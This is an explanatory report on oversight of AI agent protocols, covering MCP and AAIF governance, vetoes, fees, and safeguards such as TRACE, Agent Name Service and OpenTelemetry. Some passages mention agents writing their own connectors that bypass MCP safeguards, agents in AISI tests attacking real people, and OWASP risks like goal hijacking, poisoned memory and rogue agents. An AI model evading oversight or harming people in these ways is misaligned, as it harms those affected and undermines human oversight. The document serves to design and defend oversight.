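Speed is the most obvious difference. Kubernetes took about three years to win over its main rivals, while MCP had OpenAI's support after four months. Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP had as many potential servers after 15 months as the internet had connected computers after roughly two decades. The internet comparison makes MCP's growth look more impressive than it was, because it uses Stein's unchecked total and because writing a small server program is much easier than connecting a computer to a network was in the 1970s.

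Even so, people who want to add a safeguard have much less time to do so before thousands of developers depend on the existing design. Changing the design after that is harder but still possible. The maintainers made a major change to the protocol with the stateless release of July 2026, 20 months after launch.

AI may also weaken the incentive to use a shared format. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. This assistance helps explain why the number of servers grew so quickly, but it could also make MCP easier to abandon. If an agent can write its own connector in a few minutes, writing 10,000 connectors is a much smaller burden than it was for human programmers. Stein raises the possibility that agents will make tools as they need them for particular tasks, in which case fewer tools would be public. An agent that did this could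 bypass MCP's safeguards, but not the checks run by the service it connects to.

Companies that offer Kubernetes mostly run the same underlying code, and the CNCF certifies that their versions are compatible. A safeguard added to that code can reach them all through an update. By contrast, a new approval rule in MCP needs action from every maker of agent applications.

TCP/IP and MCP also differ in who funded them. The Defense Department paid for TCP/IP as a research project, whereas private companies paid for MCP and, as Bucknall and colleagues observe, may treat their protocols as commercial assets. Kubernetes is the closer parallel to MCP in its funding. A public funder can attach conditions, as ARPA did when it forced its contractors to change protocols in 1983. No government has that power over MCP, although governments can still influence it as regulators or large customers. But public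 funding does not guarantee safety, and the protocol ARPA required could not verify where a message came from.

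## Choosing a host and using what exists

Someone with an oversight safeguard can add it to a project that already has users, start a new project at a foundation, or take it to a group that publishes security guidance. An existing project reaches developers sooner, but its maintainers have to agree to the change. The founders of a new project can set their own rules but start without users. Guidance is the easiest to publish, but it has no effect until developers act on it.

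The Linux Foundation's own research suggests that much of the work remains. In *Open Source and the Future of AI*, Carter and Hermansen (2026) write that essential safeguards are "almost entirely missing from current agent communication protocols".

### How the Linux Foundation reached its finding

The finding comes from a half-day, invitation-only forum that the foundation held in San Francisco on 26 February 2026. Guests split into four discussions under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat remarks but not name the speakers. In the discussion on security and privacy, experts warned that agents were communicating with almost no authentication (checking who is calling) or encryption. One participant said of these protections in MCP that "it's all missing".

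Carter and Hermansen's report summarises and analyses a conversation, so it is weaker evidence than an audit of the protocols would be. "All missing" was too strong for MCP's specification, which had included a way to authorise access to internet servers since March 2025. The complaint may have been fairer about the systems that companies were running. Participants feared, for example, that three healthcare agents that route patients to doctors could leak medical histories in messages nobody could inspect.

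The Linux Foundation hosts MCP, so it had little reason to exaggerate the protocol's faults. But it had some interest in the remedy, since participants recommended that the AAIF take on projects to verify trust in agents and monitor what they do. Participants in another discussion suggested a global directory of agents, similar to the internet's domain name system, but didn't agree on whether a central authority should vouch for identities. By November the Linux Foundation had taken on one project for evidence about agents and another for naming them.

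### The AAIF's ten projects

The AAIF had ten projects by 22 October 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four new ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. They fall into four rough groups:

- Connecting agents to other programs: MCP, for tools and data; Agent2Agent, for communication between agents; and Open Responses, a common format for requests to models from different companies.
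- Managing traffic: agentgateway and Agent Router, two gateways for requests to models and tools.
- Instructing agents: AGENTS.md, for coding agents, and Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them.
- Running and training agents: goose, an agent that can run entirely on the user's own computer; OpenSandbox, which creates isolated environments; and OpenEnv, a framework for building the simulated settings in which developers train agents.

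Judging by their descriptions in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects*, none of the ten projects has identity, approval, audit records or incident reporting as its main purpose. The gateways and OpenSandbox are the most useful for oversight. A company can use a gateway to control which tools its agents reach, as long as the agents' traffic goes through it.

OpenSandbox can also help with agents that don't use MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that copies a project, installs other software and runs tests. On an ordinary computer, the agent might reach files unrelated to its task. Many companies offer sandboxes, but each has its own commands for creating one, setting up its network and deleting it. OpenSandbox provides a common set of commands. A safeguard in the sandbox, such as blocking most internet addresses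 by default, would apply to anything the agent ran there.

### Admission and the Sandbox phase

Developers apply to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) through a public form on GitHub and then present their project to its Technical Committee. The committee votes, and the governing board gives final approval. The developers don't have to belong to a member company. Those whose project the committee declines can reapply after three months if they have made "tangible progress", according to the AAIF.

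Until recently, even the lowest phase required wide use in production. Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, argues that a foundation with this requirement "only ever admits work that has already won". Surtani, the AAIF's chief technology officer, says the requirement came from the CNCF, which started with Kubernetes at a time when cloud computing was nearly ten years old. The AAIF has therefore added a phase called Sandbox, which is unrelated to the sandboxes that contain agents. There are now three phases:

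- Sandbox: a project needs a working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible argument that it ought to exist.
- Growth: two unaffiliated organisations must use the project in production, and at least two organisations must have contributed code over six months. A sponsor on the Technical Committee also has to accept its written growth plan.
- Impact: the project must be in use on a wide scale.

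Sandbox projects get standard infrastructure and a neutral home, but no funding or marketing. The AAIF checks on them after six months. If they haven't applied for Growth within twelve months, the committee discusses whether to archive them. Surtani promises annual figures on how many projects enter, graduate and leave, and says that if none has been archived after two years, the AAIF is being too conservative.

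This makes it much easier to bring in a new safeguard, because someone with working code and a good argument no longer needs a large user base first. But the criteria Surtani lists measure adoption, community and commitment to the foundation, not whether a safeguard works. The twelve-month limit could also disadvantage safeguards that mainly benefit outsiders. A channel for reporting harm, for example, costs an operator money and brings in complaints, yet two organisations would have to adopt it voluntarily before it could graduate.

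### What the working groups have published

Members of the AAIF discuss shared problems in its seven working groups. Besides the groups on identity, observability and security mentioned earlier, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* listed four others in May 2026: accuracy and reliability; agentic commerce; governance, risk and regulatory alignment; and workflows and process integration. The security group is meant to establish "the industry benchmark for secure agentic operations", and the observability group covers "audit & forensics". All 14 chairs and co-chairs worked for companies.

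The working groups have published little that a developer could follow as a standard. An index of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) website from 21 October 2026 lists more than 100 blog posts but no specification or report from a working group. In early December, the home page said the groups were working together to maintain a glossary and a map of the field, so that they all use the same definitions. The groups may be sharing drafts elsewhere, such as on GitHub. The foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* tells newcomers that the working groups are where "priorities actually get set", so joining one may still be a good way to find allies.

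Some of the blog posts deal with oversight. One describes a design for agents that pause until a person approves an action. Another covers the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, which puts approvals and overrides in a written form that others can check. These posts are proposals and advice, and the protocol is not one of the AAIF's ten projects.

### TRACE: evidence of what an agent ran

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for signed records of how an agent ran. OPAQUE, which sells software that protects data during processing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that it would host the project. The developers had aimed to place the project in the AAIF, but TRACE wasn't on the AAIF's list of projects in October.

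The format relies on the ability of some newer processors to run a program in a protected area and calculate a fingerprint, or hash, of the software loaded there. This short code changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the hash with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer, so the company running the agent can't easily fake the result.

The sample record that TRACE published in June, for an agent that processes payments, contains:

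- an identifier for the agent, and the time of the record
- the model's maker, name and version, with a fingerprint of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)
- the type of processor and the fingerprint of the software it loaded
- a fingerprint of the policy the agent ran under, and whether the system enforced that policy
- the sensitivity of the data, here "confidential"
- the number of tool calls, here three, and a fingerprint of the full list of calls
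- details of how the developers built the software
- the verdict of a separate service that checked the evidence
- a link to a public registry that allows new entries but no changes to old ones

Anyone who receives the record can check it without contacting the company that issued it. They verify the signature, compare the software's fingerprint with the expected value, and look up the entry in the registry. They then decide how far to trust the agent. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, the internet standard behind the record's format, gives the example of allowing payments only up to a set limit.

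But a fingerprint doesn't reveal the data it was made from. An investigator with only the TRACE record would know that the agent made three tool calls, but not what they were or what the policy said. If the operator hands over the full list of calls and the policy, the investigator can confirm that nobody has edited either since. The TRACE project says that each field is independently verifiable, but the model in its sample is one of Anthropic's. Anthropic doesn't release its weights, so an outsider would need a trusted fingerprint from the company to compare.

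A valid record also doesn't mean the policy was good. In the AISI tests, for example, the policy allowed internet access, so a TRACE record could have shown that the system was enforcing its policy while the agents attacked real people. The sample has no field for human approval either, although a policy could require approval and the list of calls could include it.

The June version, 0.1, was a developer preview, and its developers warned that later versions might be incompatible. It supported certain processors from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, plus a platform from OPAQUE. An agent on an ordinary laptop usually could not produce this kind of record.

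### Agent Name Service: linking an agent to an owner

The Agent Name Service (ANS) uses internet domain names to identify agents. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed it as a universal directory for agents. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, simplified the names and added a public log. Their authors include people from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, Cisco and the security nonprofit OWASP. Registration in their April 2026 draft works like this:

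1. A company asks a registration authority to register an agent, for example version 1.0.0 of a text-analysis agent at sentiment-analyzer.example.com.
2. The authority checks that the company controls that domain. The company proves it by placing a code in the domain's settings or on its website, a method that ordinary websites already use to get security certificates.
3. The agent receives two certificates. One is a normal website certificate for the domain, and the other is for this exact version of the agent.
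4. The authority enters the registration in a public log, where nobody can later change or remove it without leaving evidence.
5. Before dealing with the agent, another agent or service checks the certificates. For riskier transactions it can also check a protected record in the domain's settings, and then the log.

Anyone can read the log without an account. If someone else takes control of the domain, the authority must revoke the old registration once it detects the change.

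Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's agent. An attacker could set up a fake agent on a similar-looking domain with a valid website certificate. Basic ANS registration doesn't fully solve this problem because it requires only control of a domain, so the attacker could register the fake agent under the fake domain. The payment agent needs to know the supplier's real domain in advance or see proof of which legal organisation is behind the domain. ANS supports such proof, including an international identifier for companies, but makes it optional.

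The draft also requires a new registration whenever the agent's software changes, to stop a supplier from passing a security audit and then quietly switching models. But the log records only the version the company declared, and the monitoring service compares public records with the log without inspecting the running program, so an undeclared change could go unnoticed. TRACE is better suited to catching this because it takes a fingerprint of the software that ran.

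ANS does less to show who an agent is working for. Every running copy of the same version has the same name, so if a million customers use one company's assistant, the name identifies the company but not the customer. Tracing an action to a particular user would still require the company's own records. Courtney and colleagues also state that the registration authority doesn't judge whether an agent behaves well, which they leave to outside auditors and reputation services.

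The draft was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 15 October 2026. On 10 November the Linux Foundation launched ANS as one of its projects, with seven specification documents and support from 11 organisations. Another Linux Foundation project, the AGNTCY agent directory, can already verify ANS identities. The announcement calls this "early adoption" and gives no count of registered agents.

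### OpenTelemetry: a record of each step

OpenTelemetry is a widely used CNCF project for recording what software does. It came from merging two older projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Surtani cites the merger as an example of how painful it is to sort out governance late. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents specify what to call each step and what details to record, so that one monitoring tool can read data from many products.

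A trace is a record of one task, made up of steps called spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. The trace for the San Francisco weather request described earlier would normally contain a span for the agent's whole run. That span would contain a call to the model, the execution of the "weather_current" tool, and a second call to the model to write the answer. Each span has a start and end time, and fields such as the type of operation and the company providing the model.

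The biggest omission for supervision is content. By default, the conventions leave out the user's messages, the model's answers, and the inputs and results of tool calls, because these may be private. Developers have to opt in to recording them. Otherwise, a trace can show that an agent used an email tool at 14:02, but not who received the email or what it said.

The conventions also have no standard span for human approval, so companies will probably record approvals in different ways. The traces are not tamper-resistant by themselves. The application produces them and the operator stores them. Operators often keep only a sample to save money. Sampling is reasonable for finding out why a program is slow, but an investigator may need a trace that the operator discarded.

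The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the ones for AI and MCP had "Development" status in May 2026. Another vendor, OpenObserve, advises customers to treat the agent fields as provisional. One version, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry told existing tools not to switch to newer names by default, so that users' dashboards wouldn't break. As a result, an auditor who collects traces from two products may find the same fact under two names.

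### Groups that publish guidance

OWASP, best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The risks include attackers hijacking an agent's goals, agents misusing tools or privileges, poisoned memory, and "rogue agents" that depart from their intended behaviour. Another risk is that people trust an agent too much and approve something harmful, which an approval prompt alone does not prevent. The list gives developers and buyers a common checklist, but a product can't conform to it in the way it can conform to a protocol.

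The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group at the standards consortium OASIS, has published principles for designing secure agents, a classification of MCP's security problems and, in 2026, a paper on agent identity. The paper covers how to prove an agent's identity, keep checking what it may do, and delegate permissions safely. Ian Molloy of IBM, who co-leads the work, warned that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful". Someone who has a well-argued safeguard but no code could reasonably propose it to the coalition.

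The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, works on the security of open-source software in general. One of its tools, Scorecard, automatically rates projects' security practices, and guests at the February forum recommended adding reviews specific to agents. In May 2026 the foundation received a proposal to host the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft had approved for open-source release. The foundation's entry checklist requires at least three maintainers from two or more organisations, while the AAIF's Sandbox requires only one maintainer.

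A toolkit with the same name had already gone to LF AI & Data, another Linux Foundation group, in March. The Agent Governance Toolkit's *LF AI & Data Foundation — Sandbox Project Proposal* (2026) lists policy enforcement, checks on trust between agents, and "kill-switch controls". Evidently, more than one host can suit the same kind of safeguard. LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups for Trust* describes another option, a group drafting a way to run MCP and Agent2Agent over a separate protocol for establishing trust.

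### Which oversight functions the projects cover

The table compares the eight oversight functions with the AAIF's projects, TRACE, ANS and OpenTelemetry, all of which belong to the Linux Foundation or one of its funds. "Covered" means that a binding rule or working software exists for the main task, not just a proposal or guidance. Operators still have to use that rule or software properly.

| Function | Status | What exists and what is missing |
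|---|---|---|
| Identification | Partly covered | ANS links an agent to a domain owner, but not to a particular user or running copy |
| Permissions | Covered | MCP requires servers to have access controls; agentgateway and Agent Router manage access to tools |
| Approval | Partly covered | MCP recommends asking the user, but a server can't verify that anyone approved |
| Records | Partly covered | OpenTelemetry records steps without protecting them; TRACE can reveal tampering but contains little detail |
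| Monitoring | Partly covered | OpenTelemetry supplies data and gateways can block calls, but operators must decide what counts as suspicious |
| Stopping and undoing | Partly covered | OpenSandbox can shut down an agent's environment, but there is no common way to stop all sub-agents or undo actions |
| Containment | Covered | OpenSandbox isolates agents, and goose can restrict their network access |
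| Reporting | Absent | ANS could help a victim find the operator, but no project provides a channel for reports |

The projects cover permissions and containment best. A company can largely handle these two functions alone, and they protect its own systems. Identification and reporting have a greater need for a common standard but are further behind. ANS, which covers identification, became a Linux Foundation project only in November 2026, and reporting has no project. Companies have an obvious reason to pay for tools that protect them from their own agents, but much less reason to make it easier for other people to complain.

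Some gaps may be smaller than they look, because operators can combine the projects. For example, an operator could keep a full OpenTelemetry trace and put its fingerprint in a TRACE record. An investigator could then read the details and check that nobody had changed them. Someone would still have to write the rules for combining the two, and the operator would have to turn on content recording.

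For other safeguards, the choice of host affects who benefits. Adding a standard record of human approval to OpenTelemetry, for example, would mostly help a company's own staff work out what happened. Adding it as a field in TRACE could give outsiders evidence after the event. But if a server has to check for approval before it deletes a file, the record must arrive with the request, which makes MCP the natural place for the rule.

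## Reading the charter: votes, vetoes and fees

Anyone proposing that MCP servers check for human approval should first find out who can accept the proposal, who can block it, and who can change the decision procedure. Most of the answers are in the AAIF's charter, its membership page and the project's governance page. Announcements are a poor guide to these questions. The AAIF describes itself as a neutral home, but Bucknall and colleagues advise readers to treat such descriptions critically and look at how a project operates in practice.

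MCP's own governance page matters most for adding a new rule to MCP. The AAIF's charter matters most for starting a new project, such as the missing channel for reporting harm, or for getting money to test or promote a safeguard.

### Who has a seat

The AAIF has platinum, gold, silver and associate members. Its charter caps platinum membership at eight, and the same companies have filled those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board. The gold members together elect one more, and silver and associate members have no seats.

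The Technical Committee consists of one person from each platinum member, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and has no seat for gold members. A new project needs the approval of both the committee and the board, so the same eight companies vote on it twice. The only other voter is the representative gold members share on the board.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed only eight members in July 2026. None was from Block, so that company's seat may have been empty. Nalley was the chair, and April Kyle Nassi of Google was the treasurer. Anthropic's representative was an intellectual property lawyer, while most of the others worked on products or engineering. Zhong Wu of Shopify held the gold seat.

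It is less clear who holds the gold seat now. *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* (Linux Foundation, 15 September 2026) reports that Matt Vasey of the Gates Foundation is "taking a seat on the AAIF board". The Gates Foundation is a gold member, so Vasey may have replaced Wu, or the board may have grown. Bucknall and colleagues checked the charter three weeks later and still found a single seat for all gold members, which makes a replacement more likely.

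### The three-year veto

Some platinum members can do more than vote. During a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that has contributed a project to the AAIF can veto:

- an amendment to the charter
- a new rule or policy
- an increase in the number of platinum members
- the admission of another project.

Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power, and any one of them can block a decision. The AAIF appears to be the only Linux Foundation fund with such a startup period. If the period began at the launch, it will end in December 2028.

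Suppose a group of universities builds a working channel for reporting harm by agents and wants the AAIF to host it. The Technical Committee would have to vote for it, the board would have to approve it, and any of the three companies could veto it. Two of those companies sell agents that could be the subject of the reports. If the universities also wanted a board seat for associate members, they would need an amendment to the charter, which the same three companies could block.

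The AAIF has admitted seven projects since its launch, including one from Alibaba and a protocol that Google created, so the veto holders have not kept competitors' work out. Their veto doesn't cover technical decisions inside MCP, where two of the maintainers have a separate veto.

Google probably doesn't have a veto, but a statement from the AAIF would be needed to settle it. Google is a platinum member, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol it created joined the AAIF in August 2026. If that counts as a contribution by Google, the company became the fourth veto holder. But Google had already given the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, so the move may have been a transfer within the Linux Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the move in the name of the project's community, not Google. Bucknall and colleagues checked the charter nearly six weeks after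 the announcement and still named only three companies as veto holders, though they don't discuss Google's case.

There is no public sign that the AAIF has amended the charter since Bucknall and colleagues checked it on 6 October. The platinum limit, at least, was still in force on 22 October.

### What the fees buy

The membership page of the Agentic AI Foundation gave these prices on 22 October 2026:

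| Tier | Already a Linux Foundation member | Not yet a member |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight, none available) | $350,000 | $370,000 |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Silver, 5,000 or more staff | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| Silver, 2,000 to 4,999 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Silver, 500 to 1,999 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Silver, 100 to 499 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Silver, under 100 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
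| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | Free |

Companies must belong to the Linux Foundation to join the AAIF, which presumably explains the higher prices in the last column. The silver price depends on the headcount of the ultimate parent company, so a small subsidiary of a large bank pays the top silver rate.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) promised platinum members "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" in an earlier version of its *Members* page. By October it had replaced this with "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy. Both versions include the guaranteed board seat, so the AAIF seems to have changed only the wording.

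A silver member can join a working group, propose a new one and chair it. For a company with fewer than 100 staff, silver membership is a cheap way to take part in discussions about identity or audit records. Associate members can also propose working groups, but have no vote. One of them is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, which runs its own programme on standards for agents. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed NIST among the new associates in October.

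A charity that wants a vote on the board would have to join at the gold level, at a list price of $200,000, and then win an election among dozens of companies. People harmed by an agent, and groups that represent them, have no seat in any tier.

Board votes depend on when a company joined as well as how much it pays. At list prices, the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million between them and have eight board seats. At least 46 organisations have joined at the gold level, and if all are still members on standard terms, they pay $9.2 million between them and have one seat. Platinum membership costs $150,000 more than gold, but a ninth company can't buy it unless one of the eight leaves or the AAIF raises the limit.

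### Eight members out of 305

The AAIF announced on 22 October that it had 305 members. It gave two figures for the number that had joined that quarter, 58 and 60, and EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) found that 58 fits the total. The eight platinum companies make up 2.6% of the members but hold 8 of the 9 board seats, or 89%. If the Gates Foundation's seat is an additional one, they hold 8 of 10, or 80%.

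Uneven representation is normal in foundations with paid tiers, so it is fairer to compare the AAIF with others under the same parent. The CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes, gives every platinum member a board seat, as the AAIF does. But it also gives gold members one seat for every five members and silver members one for every ten, with a limit of three seats per tier. Four more seats go to the chair of its technical committee, the chair of a board for companies that use its software, and two programmers elected from its projects.

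The AAIF has more than enough members to fill the gold and silver seats under the CNCF's formula, which reaches its limits at 15 gold and 30 silver members. It's FOSS reported 18 gold and 23 silver members at the launch. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added 18 gold and 79 silver in February, then 7 gold and 33 silver in October. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) names three more gold members, Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo. In total, at least 46 gold and 135 silver members have joined. This leaves out anyone who joined in the spring and the silver members who joined over the summer, and some members may have left.

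The PyTorch Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund for software that developers use to build AI models, is more generous to gold members. It gives them one board seat for every three members, with no maximum in the summary by Bucknall and colleagues. Applying each formula to the AAIF's membership gives:

| Board seats | AAIF's rules | CNCF's formula | PyTorch's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | 8 | 8 |
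| Gold | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Silver | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Others | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 28 |
| Platinum share | 89% | 44% | 29% |

Under the CNCF's formula, the eight companies would need two more votes for a simple majority. They might get those votes easily, since the technical chair or an elected programmer could also work for a platinum member. A board of 28, as in the PyTorch column, would be awkward to run, and PyTorch's founders may not have expected so many gold members.

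The CNCF has no limit on platinum members either. If the AAIF used the CNCF's formula and ten gold members upgraded to platinum, platinum companies would hold 18 of 28 seats, again a majority. The formula would therefore still let the highest-paying members control the board, but the same eight companies couldn't keep control if enough others were willing to pay for platinum membership.

The technical committees differ more. The CNCF's committee has 11 members. The governing board elects six, companies that use the software elect two, maintainers of the foundation's more established projects elect one, and the committee itself chooses the last two. Nobody can get a seat just by paying, but sponsors still have a strong influence through the six members the board elects.

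The CNCF has a separate advisory body for companies that run its software internally and don't sell it. For agents, the equivalent users might be hospitals or banks, which have to supervise an agent's work and answer for its mistakes. The AAIF has no such body. Bloomberg arguably speaks for users on the AAIF's board, and banks can join as gold members, but so can companies that mainly sell agents.

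The CNCF's charter also lists neutrality as a value and rejects "pay-to-play" decision-making. Bucknall and colleagues found no section on values in the AAIF's charter, and no policy on conflicts of interest. Members could cite a statement of values when objecting to a decision, though it wouldn't change any votes.

### Who decides inside MCP

A separate hierarchy makes technical decisions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance rules as of early December 2026, ordinary maintainers run particular parts of the project, such as a software kit. Six core maintainers steer the specification, vote on proposals, and appoint or remove ordinary maintainers. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, rank above them. Their role is also known as "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title that open-source projects often give a founder who has the final say.

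Under the Model Context Protocol's rules on roles, each lead maintainer can act alone to veto any decision by other maintainers and to appoint or remove core maintainers. The position is for life, and nobody can reach it through the usual promotion steps.

If one lead leaves, the other chooses the replacement. If both leave, the core maintainers have 30 days to elect someone by majority vote, and they run the project by two-thirds vote until then. In early December 2025, the leads were Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, the protocol's other inventor. Spahr-Summers has since stepped back, and Delimarsky has replaced him. If the project followed its written rule, Soria Parra chose Delimarsky alone.

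Changing the governance rules takes several steps:

1. A lead maintainer proposes the change in writing, with reasons and exact wording. Nobody else can do this.
2. The proposal stays open for comment for at least five days.
3. Two thirds of the core maintainers approve it in a recorded vote. The leads belong to this group, so with the current eight people it takes six votes.
4. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company to which MCP legally belongs, gives its approval.

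Bucknall and colleagues write that any decision to increase accountability "can only be made by two people". This is slightly too strong, because the two leads also need the votes of four of the six others. But the leads decide whether a vote takes place, and either of them can remove the people who vote.

A core maintainer who wanted to end life terms could also try to change the rules on roles, which contain the life term, through an ordinary proposal. The leads could veto that too. Under the same rules, the project can revoke a role for breaches of the code of conduct or for long absence. The leads review core maintainers who stop taking part, but the rules don't name anyone to review a lead.

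Soria Parra explains the reasoning in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025), a proposal dated 5 December 2025, four days before Anthropic announced the donation. Before the proposal, MCP had no written rule for what would happen if a lead left. Soria Parra considered an open election and rejected it as "potentially disruptive and slow" during a change of leadership. Soria Parra also thought that letting any maintainer propose amendments might make governance unstable and that a 30-day comment period was excessive.

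A quick succession rule protects a project from a gap in leadership, but so would a temporary appointment followed by an election. The argument for a five-day comment period is that it allows "at least one meeting cycle", but the core maintainers meet every two weeks, so the period could begin and end between two meetings.

The leadership roles below the top are open to outsiders in principle. A contributor can become a member after two or three months, a maintainer after six more, and a core maintainer after another six. The full path takes at least 14 months and the last step is by invitation, although a lead can appoint someone directly. That is a long commitment for a safety researcher whose employer won't pay for the time, or who has no employer.

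The AAIF and MCP also share people. One of MCP's leads chairs the AAIF's Technical Committee, and a core maintainer is its co-chair. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, a core maintainer, sits on both the committee and the board. Bucknall and colleagues found that all of MCP's leadership worked for the eight platinum companies. Someone who fails to get a safeguard into MCP and then proposes it to the AAIF as a separate project may face some of the same people.

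### Elections, removal and a random draw

MCP's governance page compares its hierarchy to those of PyTorch and the programming language Python. Both have a check that MCP lacks. Python's founder gave up the "dictator" role in 2018, and its core developers now elect a steering council. PyTorch still has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt a rule like PyTorch's without giving up single leadership or holding regular elections.

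Active Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member steering committee to two-year terms. Companies still have influence, because many contributors work on the project as part of their jobs, but voters can replace an unpopular member when the term ends. A similar committee for MCP might have its own problems, since most voters would be developers who build with agents, and they might see an approval step as an inconvenience.

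The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) chooses its leaders through a nominating committee. Anyone can participate in the IETF, and people who do so regularly, for example by attending three of the last five meetings, can qualify for the committee. A random draw picks ten of them to serve for a year. They appoint people to the IETF's main technical and administrative bodies, mostly for two-year terms.

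The draw makes it difficult for a company to plan to control the leadership. A company can improve its odds by sending more employees to meetings, but it can't guarantee itself a place among the ten people drawn. Those ten only select the leaders, so technical decisions aren't made by people chosen by chance.

Twenty people who meet the attendance requirement can also petition to remove an appointed leader early. The petition leads to a second randomly drawn committee, which can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority. Neither the AAIF nor MCP has a procedure for its wider community to remove leaders.

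The IETF's practice is less open than its rules. The most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Critics say that companies have captured the IETF by paying employees to take part "as individuals", and that its confrontational working style keeps nonprofits out. The comparison still shows that a body responsible for widely used protocols can let its participants choose and remove leaders, though Bucknall and colleagues don't suggest that the AAIF copy the IETF.

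### The case for a small group

One defence of MCP's structure is that a small group can act quickly and keep the design consistent. The history of OSI offers some support for this. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power might even be necessary for security, since the leads could prioritise a protection without waiting for consensus. Someone who persuades both leads that servers should check for approval has overcome the biggest obstacle.

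The same structure lets two people reject a proposal, and their decision can't be appealed. Fast growth might justify this for a while, but only the AAIF's startup veto has an end date. Unhappy developers could copy the code and start a rival project, but finding backers would be hard.

Another defence is that MCP gives its roles to individuals. No company has a reserved seat, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the position. Maintainers must put the project ahead of any employer's interests, and a core maintainer who settles a dispute within a working group can't share an employer with the people involved. This is better than the arrangement on the AAIF's own committee, where each seat belongs to a company. But an employer still pays the maintainer's salary, and the rule about putting the project first is hard to enforce. Critics of the IETF likewise object to companies' use of employees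 "as individuals".

Much of the work is visible. The AAIF's Technical Committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch the meetings or the recordings. MCP maintainers must record their decisions and the discussions behind them on a shared chat server, and the leads are expected to explain their reasoning in public. Observers have no vote, but they can document why the maintainers rejected a safeguard, which is useful evidence for a regulator or a journalist. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has misused these powers.

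Platinum companies dominate the working groups less than they dominate the board. In May 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation listed two chairs from Cisco, two from IBM, and one each from Shopify, Runlayer and Diagrid. All of these companies except Diagrid are known gold members. OpenAI and Google each had a co-chair, so platinum companies held 2 of the 14 positions. The two groups most relevant to approvals and records were identity and trust, led by IBM's Grant Miller, and observability, led by Cisco's Pavan Sudheendra. The working groups can draft a safeguard and build support for it, but they cannot vote on admitting it.

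The Gates Foundation was the first philanthropic organisation to join, and its membership is the clearest sign of interest from outside the technology industry. The AAIF's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, presented it as a way to "widen the circle of people shaping what comes next". The foundation says it aims to represent low-income countries and underserved communities in areas such as health, education and farming. This could include safeguards for people affected by an agent's decisions, but supervision of agents isn't among the priorities in the announcement. If Vasey holds the shared gold seat, the foundation has one vote out of nine and no veto.

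## Writing a safeguard into the specification

Changes to the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) usually begin as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that precisely states the new rule and the reasons for it. The project introduced SEPs in July 2025, borrowing the idea from the programming languages Python and Rust. Corrections and clarifications need only an ordinary edit, but a new message field, a change to authorisation or anything controversial needs a SEP. A rule that servers must check for human approval before deleting a file would also need one.

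### From idea to release

Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, someone proposing that approval rule would go through seven steps:

1. Draft. The author posts a draft on GitHub, where others can comment. If it has no sponsor after 180 days, the maintainers close it, though the author can revive it later.
2. Sponsor. One of MCP's own working groups, which are separate from the AAIF's, has to sponsor the proposal before formal review. Core maintainers can also sponsor one, but they generally do so only for their own ideas.
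3. Agreement in the group. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for working groups, a proposal passes if no member objects within five days, or ten for a significant change. An objector has to suggest an alternative or explain what would settle the matter. If the objection stands, the group votes, and at least half of its active members have to take part.
4. Working implementation. The author builds a prototype that reviewers can run. It doesn't need to be good enough for a product, but a design on paper isn't sufficient.
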